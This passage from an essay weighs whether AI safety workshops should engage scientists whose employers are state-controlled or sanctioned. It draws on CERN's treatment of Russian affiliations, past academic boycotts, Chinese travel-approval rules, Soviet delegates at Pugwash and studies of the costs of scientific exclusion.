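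The LHC formula settled authorship but did not protect anyone's place at CERN. CERN let its agreements with Belarus and Russia lapse in June and November 2024, respectively. A spokesman said the end of the Russian agreement applied to people affiliated with Russian institutes, who numbered fewer than 500 (The Moscow Times, 2024). Russians who found another employer could stay. About 90 scientists had found jobs in Europe or the United States, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024), and CERN let the roughly 100 doctoral students who had to leave use its data for another year.

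CERN extended its separate agreement with JINR for five years. The agreement currently lets 321 JINR scientists work with CERN, according to Physics World's *Joint Institute for Nuclear Research deeply embedded in Russia's military efforts*. Some Russian physicists had hoped to carry on by moving to JINR, but CERN would not accept "new names", a source told The Insider.

The author lists now reflect the split. In its June 2026 paper *Observation of electroweak production of pairs of Z bosons in proton-proton collisions*, CMS, one of the four LHC experiments, lists 33 people under the "international laboratory" heading and five at an institute "formerly covered" by an agreement. The same five appear under the "formerly" heading in CMS's *Search for heavy top quark partners with charge 5/3*, published in November 2026, two years after the Russian agreement ended. CERN's research director had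 said that people who left would stay on papers for one year. Both papers use collisions at an energy the LHC reached years before the war, so CMS may be crediting old work, but that is a guess.

### Two boycotts of institutions

The LHC collaborations removed institutes and kept people. In two earlier disputes, organisers who objected to a state and its institutions removed the people.

Peter Ucko, an archaeologist at Southampton University, was preparing to host the 1986 congress of the International Union of Prehistoric and Protohistoric Sciences. In 1985 the British organisers barred scholars from South Africa and Namibia, which South Africa then controlled. Ucko defended the decision in his book *Academic Freedom and Apartheid* (1987). Southampton's city council and the students' union had threatened to withdraw their support if South Africans came, and archaeologists from other African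 countries might well have stayed away. The African National Congress, the main movement against apartheid, and the UN General Assembly both wanted an academic boycott. Ucko also thought it strange to defend the academic freedom of South African professors when apartheid denied that freedom to most of the country's people.

The international union withdrew its recognition on the grounds that scholars from any country should be free to attend. Many American and European archaeologists also withdrew, but the meeting went ahead as the first World Archaeological Congress.

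The critics were right that the ban hit the wrong people. Many South African archaeologists opposed apartheid, and their excavations embarrassed the government by showing that African farmers had lived in the country for well over a thousand years before Europeans settled there. Schoolbooks suggested that the two groups had arrived at about the same time.

The boycotters reasonably answered that sparing opponents of apartheid would have meant testing each scholar's politics. They could have admitted scholars as individuals while refusing official delegations and leaving South African universities off the programme. That would have made it fairly clear that the guests were attending in a personal capacity, but it probably would not have satisfied the council or the ANC, since both objected to South Africans taking part at all. The ANC moved towards a more selective boycott in 1987, when its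 president, Oliver Tambo, argued for sparing South Africans who were working against apartheid.

Mona Baker, a professor of translation studies in Manchester, ran two academic journals through a publishing house that she and her husband owned. In 2002, after signing a call to boycott Israeli institutions over the treatment of Palestinians, she asked two Israeli scholars, Miriam Shlesinger of Bar-Ilan University and Gideon Toury of Tel Aviv University, to leave the journals' boards. When they refused, she removed them.

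Baker said that her decision was political, not personal, and that she still thought of both as friends. She argued that Israeli universities were part of the state whose conduct she was protesting, so she should not keep official ties with them. Toury replied that any announcement should make clear that she had appointed him as a scholar and dismissed him as an Israeli. Other critics pointed out that Shlesinger had chaired Amnesty International's Israeli section and publicly opposed her government's policies. Stephen Greenblatt, then president of the Modern Language Association, which represents literature and language scholars in the US, condemned the dismissals in an open letter.

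Toury had the stronger argument. He and Shlesinger did not represent their universities on the boards, and their advice about articles on translation did not bind anyone in Israel. The universities' only visible link with the journals was probably the affiliation printed beside each name, which Baker could have deleted. But she had told the two scholars that she did not want an official association with any Israeli, so deleting the affiliations would not have met her objection.

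In its 2014 guidelines, the Palestinian Campaign for the Academic and Cultural Boycott of Israel wrote that scholars should not be boycotted just for being affiliated with an Israeli university. The boycott did apply to anyone representing the state or a university, such as a rector. Frank Wolf, a Republican congressman, had told NASA much the same about Chinese astronomers the year before. Both positions have the same weakness, because somebody has to decide when an ordinary professor is representing a university.

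### The principle of free participation

Critics of such boycotts often appeal to a principle now maintained by the International Science Council, which brings together more than 250 scientific unions, academies and research councils. International Science Council (2024) describes an academic boycott as a collective protest. *Freedom and responsibility in science* sets out the Council's current principles, adopted in March 2024. They include a freedom to take part in producing knowledge, which presumes that scientists can travel, associate and communicate. They also reject discrimination based on perceptions of nationality, citizenship, ethnicity, religious belief and several other characteristics, including "other social group memberships".

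Employers are not on that list. "Social group memberships" could arguably cover a Huawei engineer, but most of the examples before it are things people can't change by resigning. The previous wording, in the International Science Council's *A contemporary perspective on the free and responsible perspective of science* (2020), named political opinion, which would have protected someone like Shlesinger from exclusion for her views but not for an employer's conduct. The Council is stricter about conferences, where it expects its members to keep participation "free from discrimination of any kind" (International Science Council).

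The International Union of Pure and Applied Physics (IUPAP) holds that nobody should keep scientists out of conferences because of their nationality or affiliation (*IUPAP and conflicts*). It says it kept scientific channels open through the Cold War and apartheid (IUPAP, 2024), the opposite of what Ucko's committee did.

The International Union of Geological Sciences shows how much the omission matters. In 2022 it told its committees to end the active involvement of scientists from Russian institutions, while praising the courage of Russians who had distanced themselves from their government (IUGS). It later refused their abstracts for its 37th congress. Ludden, speaking for the union, regretted the effect on the scientists but explained that most Russian institutions depend on state money and so fall under sanctions. A Russian geologist at a German university could still apply, but for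 geologists who couldn't leave Russia, the rule had nearly the same effect as a ban based on nationality.

The best argument for treating blanket rules about employers as a form of discrimination is that some people can't easily escape them. A rule about one company leaves its engineers free to work for another employer in the same city. If the rule covers every institution in a country, people must emigrate to escape it, which is easier for a young physicist with an offer from Hamburg than for a 58-year-old with sick parents. The Royal Society opposes "blanket" boycotts based on such things as nationality and political belief, and a ban on every employer in a country comes close to a boycott based on nationality.

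The Council's principle offers less guidance on official roles. Conference organizers can refuse a ministry's delegation or a university's sponsorship and still welcome scientists from both. IEEE's individual-based participation already works roughly this way for engineers at unlisted subsidiaries. The principle also doesn't make a service legal if Treasury sanctions forbid it.

### Leaving out the employer

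Omitting the institute's name protected physicists at the LHC experiments, who might otherwise have lost authorship or waited indefinitely for papers that doctoral students needed to get jobs. The neutral wording kept them on as authors while also meeting an objection from Ukrainian scientists. *An open letter from scientists of Ukraine and diaspora* (2023) argued that each new article with a Russian affiliation gives Russia "a patina of normalcy" while it wages war.

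Anyone who wants to know where the physicists worked can find out in a few minutes. Informed readers can tell from the formula that something is missing, and the journals hold the full list. The institutes can also publish the information. A publication list from PNPI, a nuclear physics institute near St Petersburg, includes CMS papers by its staff and names four of the five people CMS now lists under the "formerly covered" heading.

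Leaving out the acknowledgement of funders is more serious, because readers use funding statements to look for conflicts of interest. The experiment issues a certificate on request, but that doesn't help readers who don't know it exists. Belle II is more open about funding. It does not show where each author works, but it names its funders and states that naming them does not imply support for anyone's politics.

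IUPAP tried a third approach, letting excluded physicists list it as their affiliation. A scientist who feels shut out of a meeting can apply to do this for that meeting only, after signing a declaration that they do not actively support war and are committed to democratic principles (IUPAP). It offers something similar for journal papers, once its Executive Council has checked that the science has no connection with non-peaceful uses (IUPAP). This lets people take part, but a reader who sees "IUPAP" beside a name may think that the person works there, which is worse than leaving the affiliation blank. The declaration also tests a scientist's politics, which Ucko's committee avoided doing, and signing it could be dangerous for someone who has to go home to Russia.

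Whether an omission misleads depends on what the reader needs to know. If hundreds of physicists measure how often a particle decays, and colleagues around the world check the analysis, one author's employer hardly affects whether the result is right. But people who sign a statement on how governments should regulate AI are offering their judgement, so readers have good reason to ask whether the signatories' employers would gain from the policy. Leaving out an affiliation with a military laboratory would be worse still, because other participants may need to know about it before deciding what to share, and some scientists have concealed such ties.

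Printing the employer's name "for identification only" tells readers where the signatory works and that they shouldn't infer the employer's agreement. Hostile readers may infer it anyway, and the employer may question the signatory, so some scientists may reasonably prefer not to sign. But if the Beijing professor does sign the workshop's statement, leaving out the laboratory's name will mostly protect the laboratory, since anyone can look up where the professor works.

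## Whether a scientist can speak independently of a state-controlled employer

The Californian hosts can invite the Beijing professor in a personal capacity, but a sceptic may doubt that anyone who works for the Chinese state has such a capacity. The argument has four steps:

1. The professor's employer or the state decides whether the professor may attend and what the professor may talk about.
2. Either of them can punish the professor later for an unwelcome remark.
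3. The professor will therefore say only what the employer permits.
4. The hosts are therefore dealing with the employer, whatever they print on the invitation.

Critics of the Pugwash conferences made a similar argument about Soviet scientists. In 1960 Senator Thomas Dodd called the conferences "communist conclaves" and treated the Americans who attended as dupes, as Paul Rubinson recounts in *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020), a collection of archival histories.

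Good evidence shows that many Chinese universities control travel and can punish speech, but this does not by itself show that their scientists cannot speak independently. People who fear punishment may still have a lot of room to speak, and an employer's tolerance of a remark does not make it the employer's own statement.

### Approval to travel and to meet foreigners

Chinese institutions use a procedure called *shenpi* ("to review and approve"). According to Zhang's *Chinese Governance of International Academic Exchanges* (2022), staff must apply to their own international office or a government body before many activities that involve foreigners. The requirement has spread to interviews with foreign media and to events that foreigners organise inside China.

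The professor would probably need approval even to join by video. In August 2020 Peking University told staff and students to apply at least 15 days before a foreign online conference, according to Times Higher Education's *Elite Chinese institution puts limits on joining foreign webinars* (2020). The notice, translated by the human rights group HRIC, treats such a conference like a temporary visit abroad. Zhang found almost identical rules at universities across China and suspects that the government coordinated them. Scholars in mainland China told Times Higher Education that the rules were not a major shift, presumably because they already needed approval to travel.

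Some institutions also control ordinary conversations. Jia Qingguo, a former dean of Peking University's School of International Relations, said some institutions require staff to get approval before meeting a foreigner, bring a colleague and write a detailed report afterwards. He said some also limit staff to two meetings a year with the same foreigner. Zhang warns that these examples are anecdotal and come from a scholar of international relations, so they may not be typical of the natural sciences.

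Computer scientists face controls too. Wuhan University's computer science department told its staff in 2023 to hand over any new passport within seven days, according to Radio Free Asia's *China slaps travel restrictions on teachers, banking sector staff* (2024). Deccan Herald's *China tightens leash on foreign travel for govt employees* describes further restrictions on state employees, including a ban on business trips for "ordinary research, exchange and study". The ban can't have stopped all academic travel, since members of Tsinghua's CISS went to New York for talks with Brookings in September 2026.

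The government has also loosened its controls at times. From 2001 it let six universities approve their own international conferences but took that power back in 2007, according to South China Morning Post's *China’s restrictions on overseas academic exchanges ‘could harm policy’*. In 2019 the education ministry let 49 more universities approve their own staff's travel. That brought the total to 75, all the universities it directly controls, according to Prest in *Chinese Ministry of Education delegates more autonomy to 49 universities*. Zhang cautions that a university may be just as strict as a ministry, because its administrators also want to avoid risk.

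Some travel rules have little to do with scientists' opinions. In 2015 the ministry limited work trips to five days in one country and travel groups to six people. Zhang traces these limits to a campaign against corruption and the waste of public money. A five-day limit may prevent the professor from staying for a holiday after the workshop, but it doesn't restrict what the professor says there.

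There is therefore strong evidence that someone in China must approve the professor's attendance, but weaker evidence that anyone approves the content. A university that asks for a conference programme can refuse a topic it dislikes, but this gives it much less control than writing the professor's remarks would.

### Punishment and party oversight

Quartz's *China has issued a new set of rules for foreign students* reports that Chinese universities have sacked professors for speaking to foreign journalists or making politically sensitive remarks. In 2017 Sun Yat-sen University barred teachers from doing ten things in class, including criticising Communist Party leaders, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese university bans staff criticising Communist*. Academics say the party plants informants who denounce outspoken professors, according to *Chinese Universities Are Enshrining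 Communist Party Control In Their Charters*, from the American radio station WFDD.

A university can make academics careful about what they say without sacking anyone. According to Zhang, the education ministry issued guidelines in 2016 telling universities to assess academics partly on whether they comply with the party's narratives. CAST's refusal to count NeurIPS papers likewise shows that a Chinese body can penalise scientists for taking part in a foreign conference without forbidding them to attend.

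Chinese scholars acknowledge that speaking to foreign audiences is risky. Wang Wen of Renmin University wrote that it is hard to find language that suits a foreign audience and also keeps to the official line. What scholars say abroad can bring criticism at home from officials, colleagues or social media users. Chen Wenling, an economist at a Beijing think tank, called for a "mistake-tolerance mechanism" for academics who speak abroad, which suggests that they can be penalized for mistakes.

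The party's rules are stricter on paper than in practice. A 1981 code of conduct forbids building personal relations with foreigners. Zhang points out that most academic exchange of the past four decades would have been impossible if officials had enforced it literally. That is some comfort to the professor, but because nearly everyone breaks the rule, officials can choose whom to punish.

How freely a scientist can speak depends heavily on the subject. In the social sciences, officials worry about opinions that damage China's image. Zhang finds less political interference in the natural sciences, where officials mainly worry that scientists might leak classified technology or research. A computer scientist may therefore be fairly free to discuss how AI systems fail, but not a classified project. AI safety dialogues complicate this division because computer scientists are asked for opinions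 on government policy.

In 2015 the Chinese government told policy think tanks to take part in public diplomacy and strengthen the country's international voice. When think-tank scholars defend Chinese policy at the workshop, the hosts can't easily tell whether they believe what they're saying or are saying it as part of their job.

### Permission and instruction

A scientist whose employer would punish some remarks may still be free to make many others. A professor who must never criticise the party leadership could still say that Chinese companies test their models badly, that a proposed treaty is unworkable or that another speaker's experiment is wrong. Some of those remarks might annoy the employer but go unpunished. How much the professor can say depends on the topic, the audience and the professor's standing at home.

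Jia's own complaints show that such room exists. He criticized policy directly in a formal proposal at China's annual political meetings in 2021, arguing that the controls on scholars had gone "beyond a reasonable degree". But Jia was a senior figure who used an official channel and argued that the controls harmed China's interests, partly by making it harder to promote its views abroad. A junior lecturer who made the same complaint to a foreign newspaper might fare much worse.

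A scientist can also say more in private than in public. The Chatham House Rule gives some protection, so a guest can admit a doubt that they would leave out of a signed statement. It gives less if the guest's employer has a colleague attend every meeting and requires a written report afterwards, because the colleague knows who said what.

The last step of the sceptic's argument also confuses permission with instruction. An employer can tolerate a scientist's attendance without telling them what position to take. A university that lets its staff publish on AI policy doesn't adopt their articles as its own policy. Similarly, a professor who has only had a travel form stamped may not represent anyone, unlike a delegate who arrives with a written brief from a ministry and represents that ministry.

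China set up an association as its counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes, drawing on eight existing institutions, including Tsinghua, Peking University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (now on the Entity List). DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) quotes the association's description of itself as "representing China in dialogue". The state supervises all eight institutions, and some belong to ministries.

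Yet individual Chinese experts had joined some of the safety institutes' meetings in San Francisco in November 2024, when China was not a member of their international network. A Tsinghua professor could speak for the association one month and attend a workshop as an individual the next. Hosts can't tell the professor's role from the employer's name, so they need to ask who is sending the professor and with what instructions.

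### Soviet scientists at Pugwash

The Soviet state tightly controlled its delegates to the early Pugwash conferences. The historian Fabian Lüscher reports in Kraft and Sachse's collection that the Communist Party's leadership approved all four members of the Soviet delegation to the first conference in 1957. The delegation's head, the chemist Aleksandr Topchiev, was a long-standing party member and a senior official of the Academy of Sciences. Vladimir Pavlichenko, officially the translator, was also monitoring the meeting for the KGB.

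The delegates had instructions as well as permission. For the second conference, in 1958, their directives were twelve pages long and covered almost every likely argument. The delegates were to use the launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, to press for a ban on nuclear weapons, and to say that peaceful nuclear installations posed no danger. When Topchiev opened a later conference by reading out a telegram from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, some Western scientists concluded that the Soviets were just repeating their government's position, and the directives suggest that they were largely right.

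Chinese participants were under similar control. Gordon Barrett, another contributor to the collection, writes that foreign relations officials "selected, prepared, and debriefed" the physicist Zhou Peiyuan for the conferences he attended between 1957 and 1960. The Chinese government then decided that Soviet, American and British interests dominated Pugwash, and no Chinese delegation attended again until 1985. Zhou supported the withdrawal, although Barrett suspects that Zhou's support reflected the political mood more than his own view.

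Topchiev nevertheless passed foreign ideas on to the Soviet leadership. In 1958 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born American physicist, suggested unofficial disarmament talks between a small group of Soviet and American scientists. Topchiev put the idea to Khrushchev with the support of Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet atomic programme, and the party leadership agreed within weeks. The talks began in Moscow in 1960 and grew into a lasting study group.

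Topchiev also passed on to the Soviet leadership an argument that he disliked and that Soviet newspaper readers could not read. In 1959 he sent the party's Central Committee a paper in which Szilard favoured a stable balance of nuclear threats, which contradicted the Soviet policy of complete disarmament. Topchiev called part of the paper "a cynical price list of cities" and advised against publishing it because the editors would have to attack it, which might damage relations with Szilard.

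In the best-known example, American scientists at Pugwash argued that missile defences could make everyone less safe, because a country that fears losing its ability to strike back will build more missiles. Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019) recount in *Article Review Forum No. 852* that Soviet participants did not accept this at first, and that the Americans worked hard to persuade them. In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences.

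There is less evidence that Soviet scientists carried home arguments about verifying a ban on nuclear tests. The documents Lüscher quotes mostly show them bringing Moscow's arguments to the conferences. In 1959 the Soviet delegates had orders to demand an immediate, total ban and to dismiss Western objections about inadequate controls. Scientists also disagreed about how many inspections would prevent cheating, so the delegates had no settled expert view to take back to Moscow. Khrushchev ended his own pause in testing ten days after a Pugwash press conference in Vienna in September 1958.

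Scientists did not always express their own views more frankly in private accounts than in public ones. The official statement from the 1960 Moscow conference described the discussions as cordial and constructive, while the Soviet scientists' internal report described quarrels and accusations and stressed that they had defended the party line. They were writing for officials who would decide whether they could attend again, so the report may exaggerate their loyalty. Lüscher notes that little evidence survives of what people said informally.

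### How historians judge their influence

Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist who worked in the Soviet archives, credits Pugwash with a significant role in the 1972 treaty and in a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. More critical writers have described scientists who campaigned for arms control as unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) report both views in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* and explain that the question is hard to settle because many of the relevant documents are still classified and informal talks leave few traces. Both views could be partly right, since Moscow could use the conferences for propaganda and still learn from them.

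Rani's case study of unofficial diplomacy, *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, tests each claim in Evangelista's account separately. The evidence that the talks changed Soviet scientists' minds looks stronger than the evidence that those scientists then persuaded their government, which Rani rates as weak but positive. Rani thinks Soviet leaders would have been about as likely to limit missile defences whether or not the scientists had convinced them that the systems were dangerous.

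One reader objected that this was hard to reconcile with calling Pugwash a "big win". Another, researching the history of arms control agreements, asked whether the talks had been necessary for the treaty. Rani thought not, but guessed that they had contributed very significantly. The second reader also warned against choosing a case because it is famous for succeeding. This matters when applying the lesson to AI, because there are few case studies of dialogues that achieved nothing.

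The sceptic is right that inviting Topchiev to Pugwash engaged the Soviet Academy, where he was a vice-president and to which he reported. Inviting him in a "personal capacity" would not have changed that. But this doesn't show talking to him was pointless, because he could take an argument to the Kremlin without ever departing from the party line in public.

### Access to officials

Topchiev could do this because he was close to power, and greater independence might have made him less useful. The Soviet scientists had to persuade their foreign colleagues that they thought for themselves and that their government listened to them. Evangelista and colleagues note that some American participants also sought credibility with their foreign counterparts by keeping in close contact with the White House.

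The organisers of the Soviet-American study group accepted members with government and military ties to secure access. Mikhail Millionshchikov, who chaired the Soviet side, was a former deputy director of the Kurchatov Institute, the centre of Soviet atomic research, according to biographical notes published by the National Security Archive. The American side included Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor and White House consultant, and a division director at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon. A rule against military-linked institutions would have excluded people whom both governments took seriously.

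The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue involves a similar trade-off. Ryan Hass of Brookings and R. David Edelman drew on seven years of the talks when they spoke in Geneva in June 2026. According to Brookings's summary, they emphasised sustained contact, the prospects for renewed government talks, and shared concerns about AI-enabled cyber and biological risks. These are reasons to value well-connected counterparts, but they don't show how freely those counterparts can speak. Nor does Edelman's point about "total deniability", which concerns what governments can disown afterwards.

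CISS carries out work for Chinese ministries. A scholar who advises the foreign ministry may be reluctant to contradict it in front of Americans, but can also tell the ministry that an American argument is better than officials expected.

Hosts should decide what they want from the professor before they worry about independence. If they want an honest opinion on whether a safety test works, independence matters far more than connections in the ministry. If they want Chinese officials to hear about the test, a less independent guest with better connections may be more useful. Problems arise when hosts choose a guest for those connections and then present the guest's views to the public as those of an independent scientist.

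### Western guests

The US government has constrained American scientists too. In the early 1960s the State Department barred members of an official arms control advisory board from pursuing separate contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash. President Johnson's security adviser later refused to arrange a greeting for the 1964 conference, and the American participants took this as a warning. Bernard Feld, a physicist at MIT, wrote that he had taken "much more of the 'establishment' attitude" at the next conference because he thought Washington was treating it as a test.

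An engineer from an American AI company may also need the company's approval to attend, may have signed a confidentiality agreement, and could lose the job for revealing too much about an unreleased model. The two positions are still not equal, because an American who loses a job can usually criticise the former employer and work elsewhere, whereas a Chinese professor may face a state that controls many other possible employers and the professor's passport. But hosts who ask Chinese guests what they are free to discuss should ask everyone else too.

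### Evidence about a particular guest

The most useful evidence of independence often predates the invitation. If the professor has publicly disagreed with the employer or a ministry about AI, that is good evidence, especially if it was in Chinese and for readers at home. General enthusiasm for AI safety is much weaker evidence because China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, so a professor who wants international cooperation on the subject may be independent or may simply agree with the government.

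Hosts can also learn from how the institution responds to an invitation. If they invite a particular scientist and it offers a vice-president instead, the vice-president will probably speak for the institution. Independence is more likely if the invited scientist comes alone, does not follow an official delegation's positions and can change the slides without approval from home. Hosts can ask in advance whether the guest must bring a colleague or file a report, though the guest may not feel able to answer in writing.

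At the meeting, prepared remarks are weaker evidence of independence than unplanned exchanges, because an employer could have read them first. A guest who concedes a point, disagrees with a colleague from the same country or admits that a Chinese system has a flaw is probably not reading from a brief. Evasion on a sensitive subject proves less. When Bertrand Russell asked Topchiev about the uprising in Hungary in 1956, Topchiev replied that no Soviet newspapers were available and that the English ones contradicted each other, but two years later he was taking Szilard's proposal to Khrushchev.

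Silence is ambiguous too, because a professor who sincerely agrees with government policy will sound much like one who is afraid to disagree. The hosts shouldn't try to find out which by pressing a guest to criticize Beijing in front of the room. Someone who has to go home and write a report can't do that safely, and a guest who tries could face consequences long after the workshop ends.

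## What exclusion costs science and what contact gives away

Science may lose something if the Californian hosts leave the Beijing professor out, and the hosts may give something away if they invite the professor. Researchers have tried to measure both effects, but mostly in settings that last much longer than a three-day workshop, such as a wartime boycott or a year in a foreign laboratory.

### The boycott of German scientists

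The most careful study of exclusion, *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018), concerns the First World War. Scientists in the Allied countries and the Central Powers (mainly Germany and Austria-Hungary) largely lost touch after 1914, and Allied scientists then organised a boycott that lasted until 1926. Organisers excluded Germans from every international conference in 1919 and from about half in 1925. Scientists also waited longer for each other's journals. One German chemistry journal reached Harvard's library in about 26 days before the war, about 500 days in 1917 and about 100 days in the early 1920s.

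The organisers of the Solvay Conferences, small meetings of leading physicists, exempted only Albert Einstein, then a professor in Berlin, from the boycott. They invited him in 1921 and 1924, but he turned down the second invitation because they had not invited any of his German colleagues.

Iaria and colleagues measured how the break affected the flow of ideas by examining the references in 35,126 papers published between 1905 and 1930. They counted only references to work from the previous five years and sorted them by whether the work came from the author's own country, a friendly country or the enemy camp. After 1914, the share going to enemy research fell by 22 percentage points relative to the share going to home research, which they describe as a decline of about 85 percent. That figure also reflects the rise in citations to home research, so it isn't the percentage of enemy citations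 that disappeared. This is also why the same method can give a decline of more than 100 percent, as it does for citations to the very best enemy research, which fell by 131 percent on this measure.

It seems more likely that scientists didn't know about new enemy research than that they refused to cite it. Citations to enemy work from before the war did not fall disproportionately, and a scientist boycotting Germans on principle would presumably have stopped citing their old papers too.

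The study then asks whether this ignorance reduced scientists' output. American biochemists had relied heavily on German research before the war, while American biologists had relied mostly on American and British work. If losing contact with Germany did the damage, the biochemists' output should have fallen more. The study makes this comparison across 8,734 scientists in many fields and countries, with an equation that in simplified form is:

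papers per year = β₁ × (reliance on enemy research × after 1914) + β₂ × (reliance on friendly foreign research × after 1914) + scientist + year + other controls

"Reliance" is the share of prewar citations in a scientist's field and country that went to the most cited research from each camp. "After 1914" equals one in the later years and zero before. The scientist terms control for lasting differences between people, and the year terms control for anything that affected everyone in the same year. β₁ measures how output changed for scientists who had depended on the enemy's best work, compared with those who had depended on their own country's.

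American biochemists published about 0.15 fewer papers a year than the comparison with biologists would predict, a drop of 33 percent. For Italian physicists, who had relied even more on enemy research, the estimated drop was 55 percent. Losing access to the top 1 percent of research did about twice as much damage as losing access to the top 3 percent. The result held when the researchers controlled for war deaths, left out chemists (some of whom had worked on poison gas), and counted only papers in journals from a scientist's own camp.

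This is strong evidence that cutting scientists off from the best foreign work harms them, but weaker evidence about boycotts, because the study measures the combined effect of the war, the late journals and the conference bans. The fall in citations was slightly larger during the boycott than during the war, so peace alone didn't restore contact. However, papers from the early 1920s were also citing research from the war years. Output in the affected fields had not recovered by 1930, four years after the boycott ended.

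### Studies of listed universities and companies

No equally convincing estimate seems to exist for universities on the Entity List. The closest study, *The impact of Economic Sanctions towards China-US Scientific Collaboration* (Lu and Xiao, 2025), covers the seven universities known as the Seven Sons of National Defence, all of which were on the list by the end of 2020. Using 361,573 publications, it finds that the universities' joint papers with American institutions grew from 2007 to 2019 and then fell, while their papers with other Chinese institutions and with partners in other countries kept growing until 2023.

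The growth in collaboration with other countries suggests that the pandemic was not the whole explanation. But Lu and Xiao acknowledge that they have not yet quantified the causal effect, and they don't compare the seven with similar unlisted universities. They also note that American officials refused visas to growing numbers of students and staff from these universities, which would have reduced joint papers even without the Commerce listings.

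At almost the same time, in 2018, the first Trump administration launched the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage that, according to The Wire China, ended up targeting mainly scholars of Chinese heritage. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) compared Chinese researchers who had previously worked with Americans to those who had worked with Europeans. They estimate that the Initiative cut the first group's yearly citations by 6 percent, with a larger effect on highly productive researchers in fields that Americans dominated. Their study has a comparison group, which Lu and Xiao's lacks, but it measures a different policy. The Initiative may have caused some of the decline at the Seven Sons.

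Studies of companies have produced conflicting results. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* found that listing increased patent applications and research spending among Chinese companies between 2017 and 2022. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, matched sanctioned firms with similar ones over 2015 to 2022 and found no increase in research spending. Neither result reveals much about universities, because a company that loses an American supplier has a commercial reason to develop a replacement.

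Being listed may soon restrict scientific cooperation further. In July 2026, *NSF's China-related Entity Ban Severely Undermines China-US Sci-Tech Cooperation* (Tang, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, reported that the US National Science Foundation intended to bar the projects it funds from cooperating with anyone on the Entity List or the 1260H list. The ban would start in fiscal year 2027. The Entity List itself does not prohibit open research with a listed university, so the ban would go well beyond it for scientists who depend on the Foundation's money.

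### Joint US-Chinese papers on AI

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.4 million AI publications from 2000 to 2025. They describe 2017 to 2021 as the peak of international collaboration and the years since 2022 as a split between rival networks. The Wire China reported that joint US-Chinese work in their data peaked in 2019. Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, also found a peak in 2019, though it was unclear at the time whether the dip afterwards was just a lag in the data. Another count, in South China Morning Post's *US-China collaboration in AI papers drops amid ongoing tech war*, shows joint papers falling from just over 10,000 in 2020 to about 9,660 in 2021.

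That is a modest fall from a high level. Digital Science's *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (2025) found that China was still the West's leading collaborator on AI.

Readers can also mistake a falling share of international papers for a falling number. *The Securitization of Science* (Wagner, 2026) gives figures for Chinese research in all subjects. China published about 604,000 papers in 2018, of which about 140,000 had a foreign co-author. In 2025 it published 1.31 million, of which about 230,000 did. The number of international papers rose by more than half, but their share fell from 23 to 18 percent because China's purely domestic output grew faster.

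Wagner also found that the international share fell by only 3 to 6 percentage points in fields such as computer science and engineering, but by 8 to 24 points in fields such as psychology and nursing. If security policy were driving scientists apart, fields with military uses should have seen the biggest falls, so this suggests that American policy does not explain the whole trend. But the figures combine all foreign partners, so a Chinese computer scientist who replaced a co-author in Boston with one in Singapore would appear unaffected. Lu and Xiao found that kind of shift at the Seven Sons.

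The 2019 peak can't show the effect of listing, because visa refusals, the China Initiative, the pandemic and the growth of Chinese research affected the same years. Most of them also affected scientists at unlisted universities. A better test would compare listed universities with similar unlisted ones before and after each listing. It might also pick up partnerships that never started, which a count of published papers misses.

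It is hard to say how much the missing papers matter. *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* found that joint work has more impact, but strong researchers probably find foreign partners more easily and might have written influential papers without them.

There is some anecdotal evidence that caution has spread to short visits. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that people worry about "whether they should even give a talk at Chinese universities".

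### Chinese military scientists abroad

The best-known evidence on what contact gives away is *Picking flowers, making honey* (Joske 2018), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank. It estimated that China's People's Liberation Army had sent more than 2,500 scientists and engineers to foreign universities since 2007. About half were doctoral students, some of whom took their whole degree abroad. The others were visiting scholars who stayed for up to a year. Both groups worked in fields such as navigation, cryptography and autonomous vehicles.

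Most of these scientists appeared to be open about where they worked. But Joske identified two dozen new cases of scientists who had hidden their military employer, at least 17 of them on trips to Australia. Some gave an out-of-date name for their institution, and others named an institute that seems not to exist. One such name, the Zhengzhou Information Science and Technology Institute, appears on more than 1,300 papers. He could trace nearly all the authors he sampled from it to the army's Information Engineering University. In at least one paper, the real university appeared in the Chinese text and the false institute in the English text.

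Scientists also hid military affiliations at conferences. Forty Chinese military scientists were on the programme of a mapping conference in Australia in December 2015. Nine gave a misleading affiliation, naming an institute that the army had merged into the Information Engineering University in 1999. Most of the others openly named a military university or an arms manufacturer.

During a long stay at the University of Agder in Norway, Hu Xiaoxiang and his supervisor there wrote five papers on hypersonic aircraft. A Norwegian government grant for offshore wind research supported the work. Norway expelled both men in January 2015 because it judged that Hu's work could help develop cruise missiles. On the papers, Hu gave his employer as the Xi'an Research Institute of High Technology, which Joske identified as a cover for the university that serves China's missile force.

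A Norwegian court overturned the expulsions that September, and Hu's lawyer said there was no evidence that he had collaborated on weapons. The government later won its appeal against the supervisor, but it is unclear whether it also appealed in Hu's case. The evidence that Hu hid his employer is much stronger than the public evidence that his research helped develop a missile.

The same is true of the report as a whole. In a publication Joske quotes, China's education ministry expected military students' training at Cambridge to strengthen the country's defence and navigation technology. This is good evidence of the programme's purpose, though officials promoting a programme have reasons to exaggerate its benefits. In discussing espionage, Joske argues that these scientists could steal secrets, but he doesn't document a theft by any of them.

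### Objections to the ASPI report

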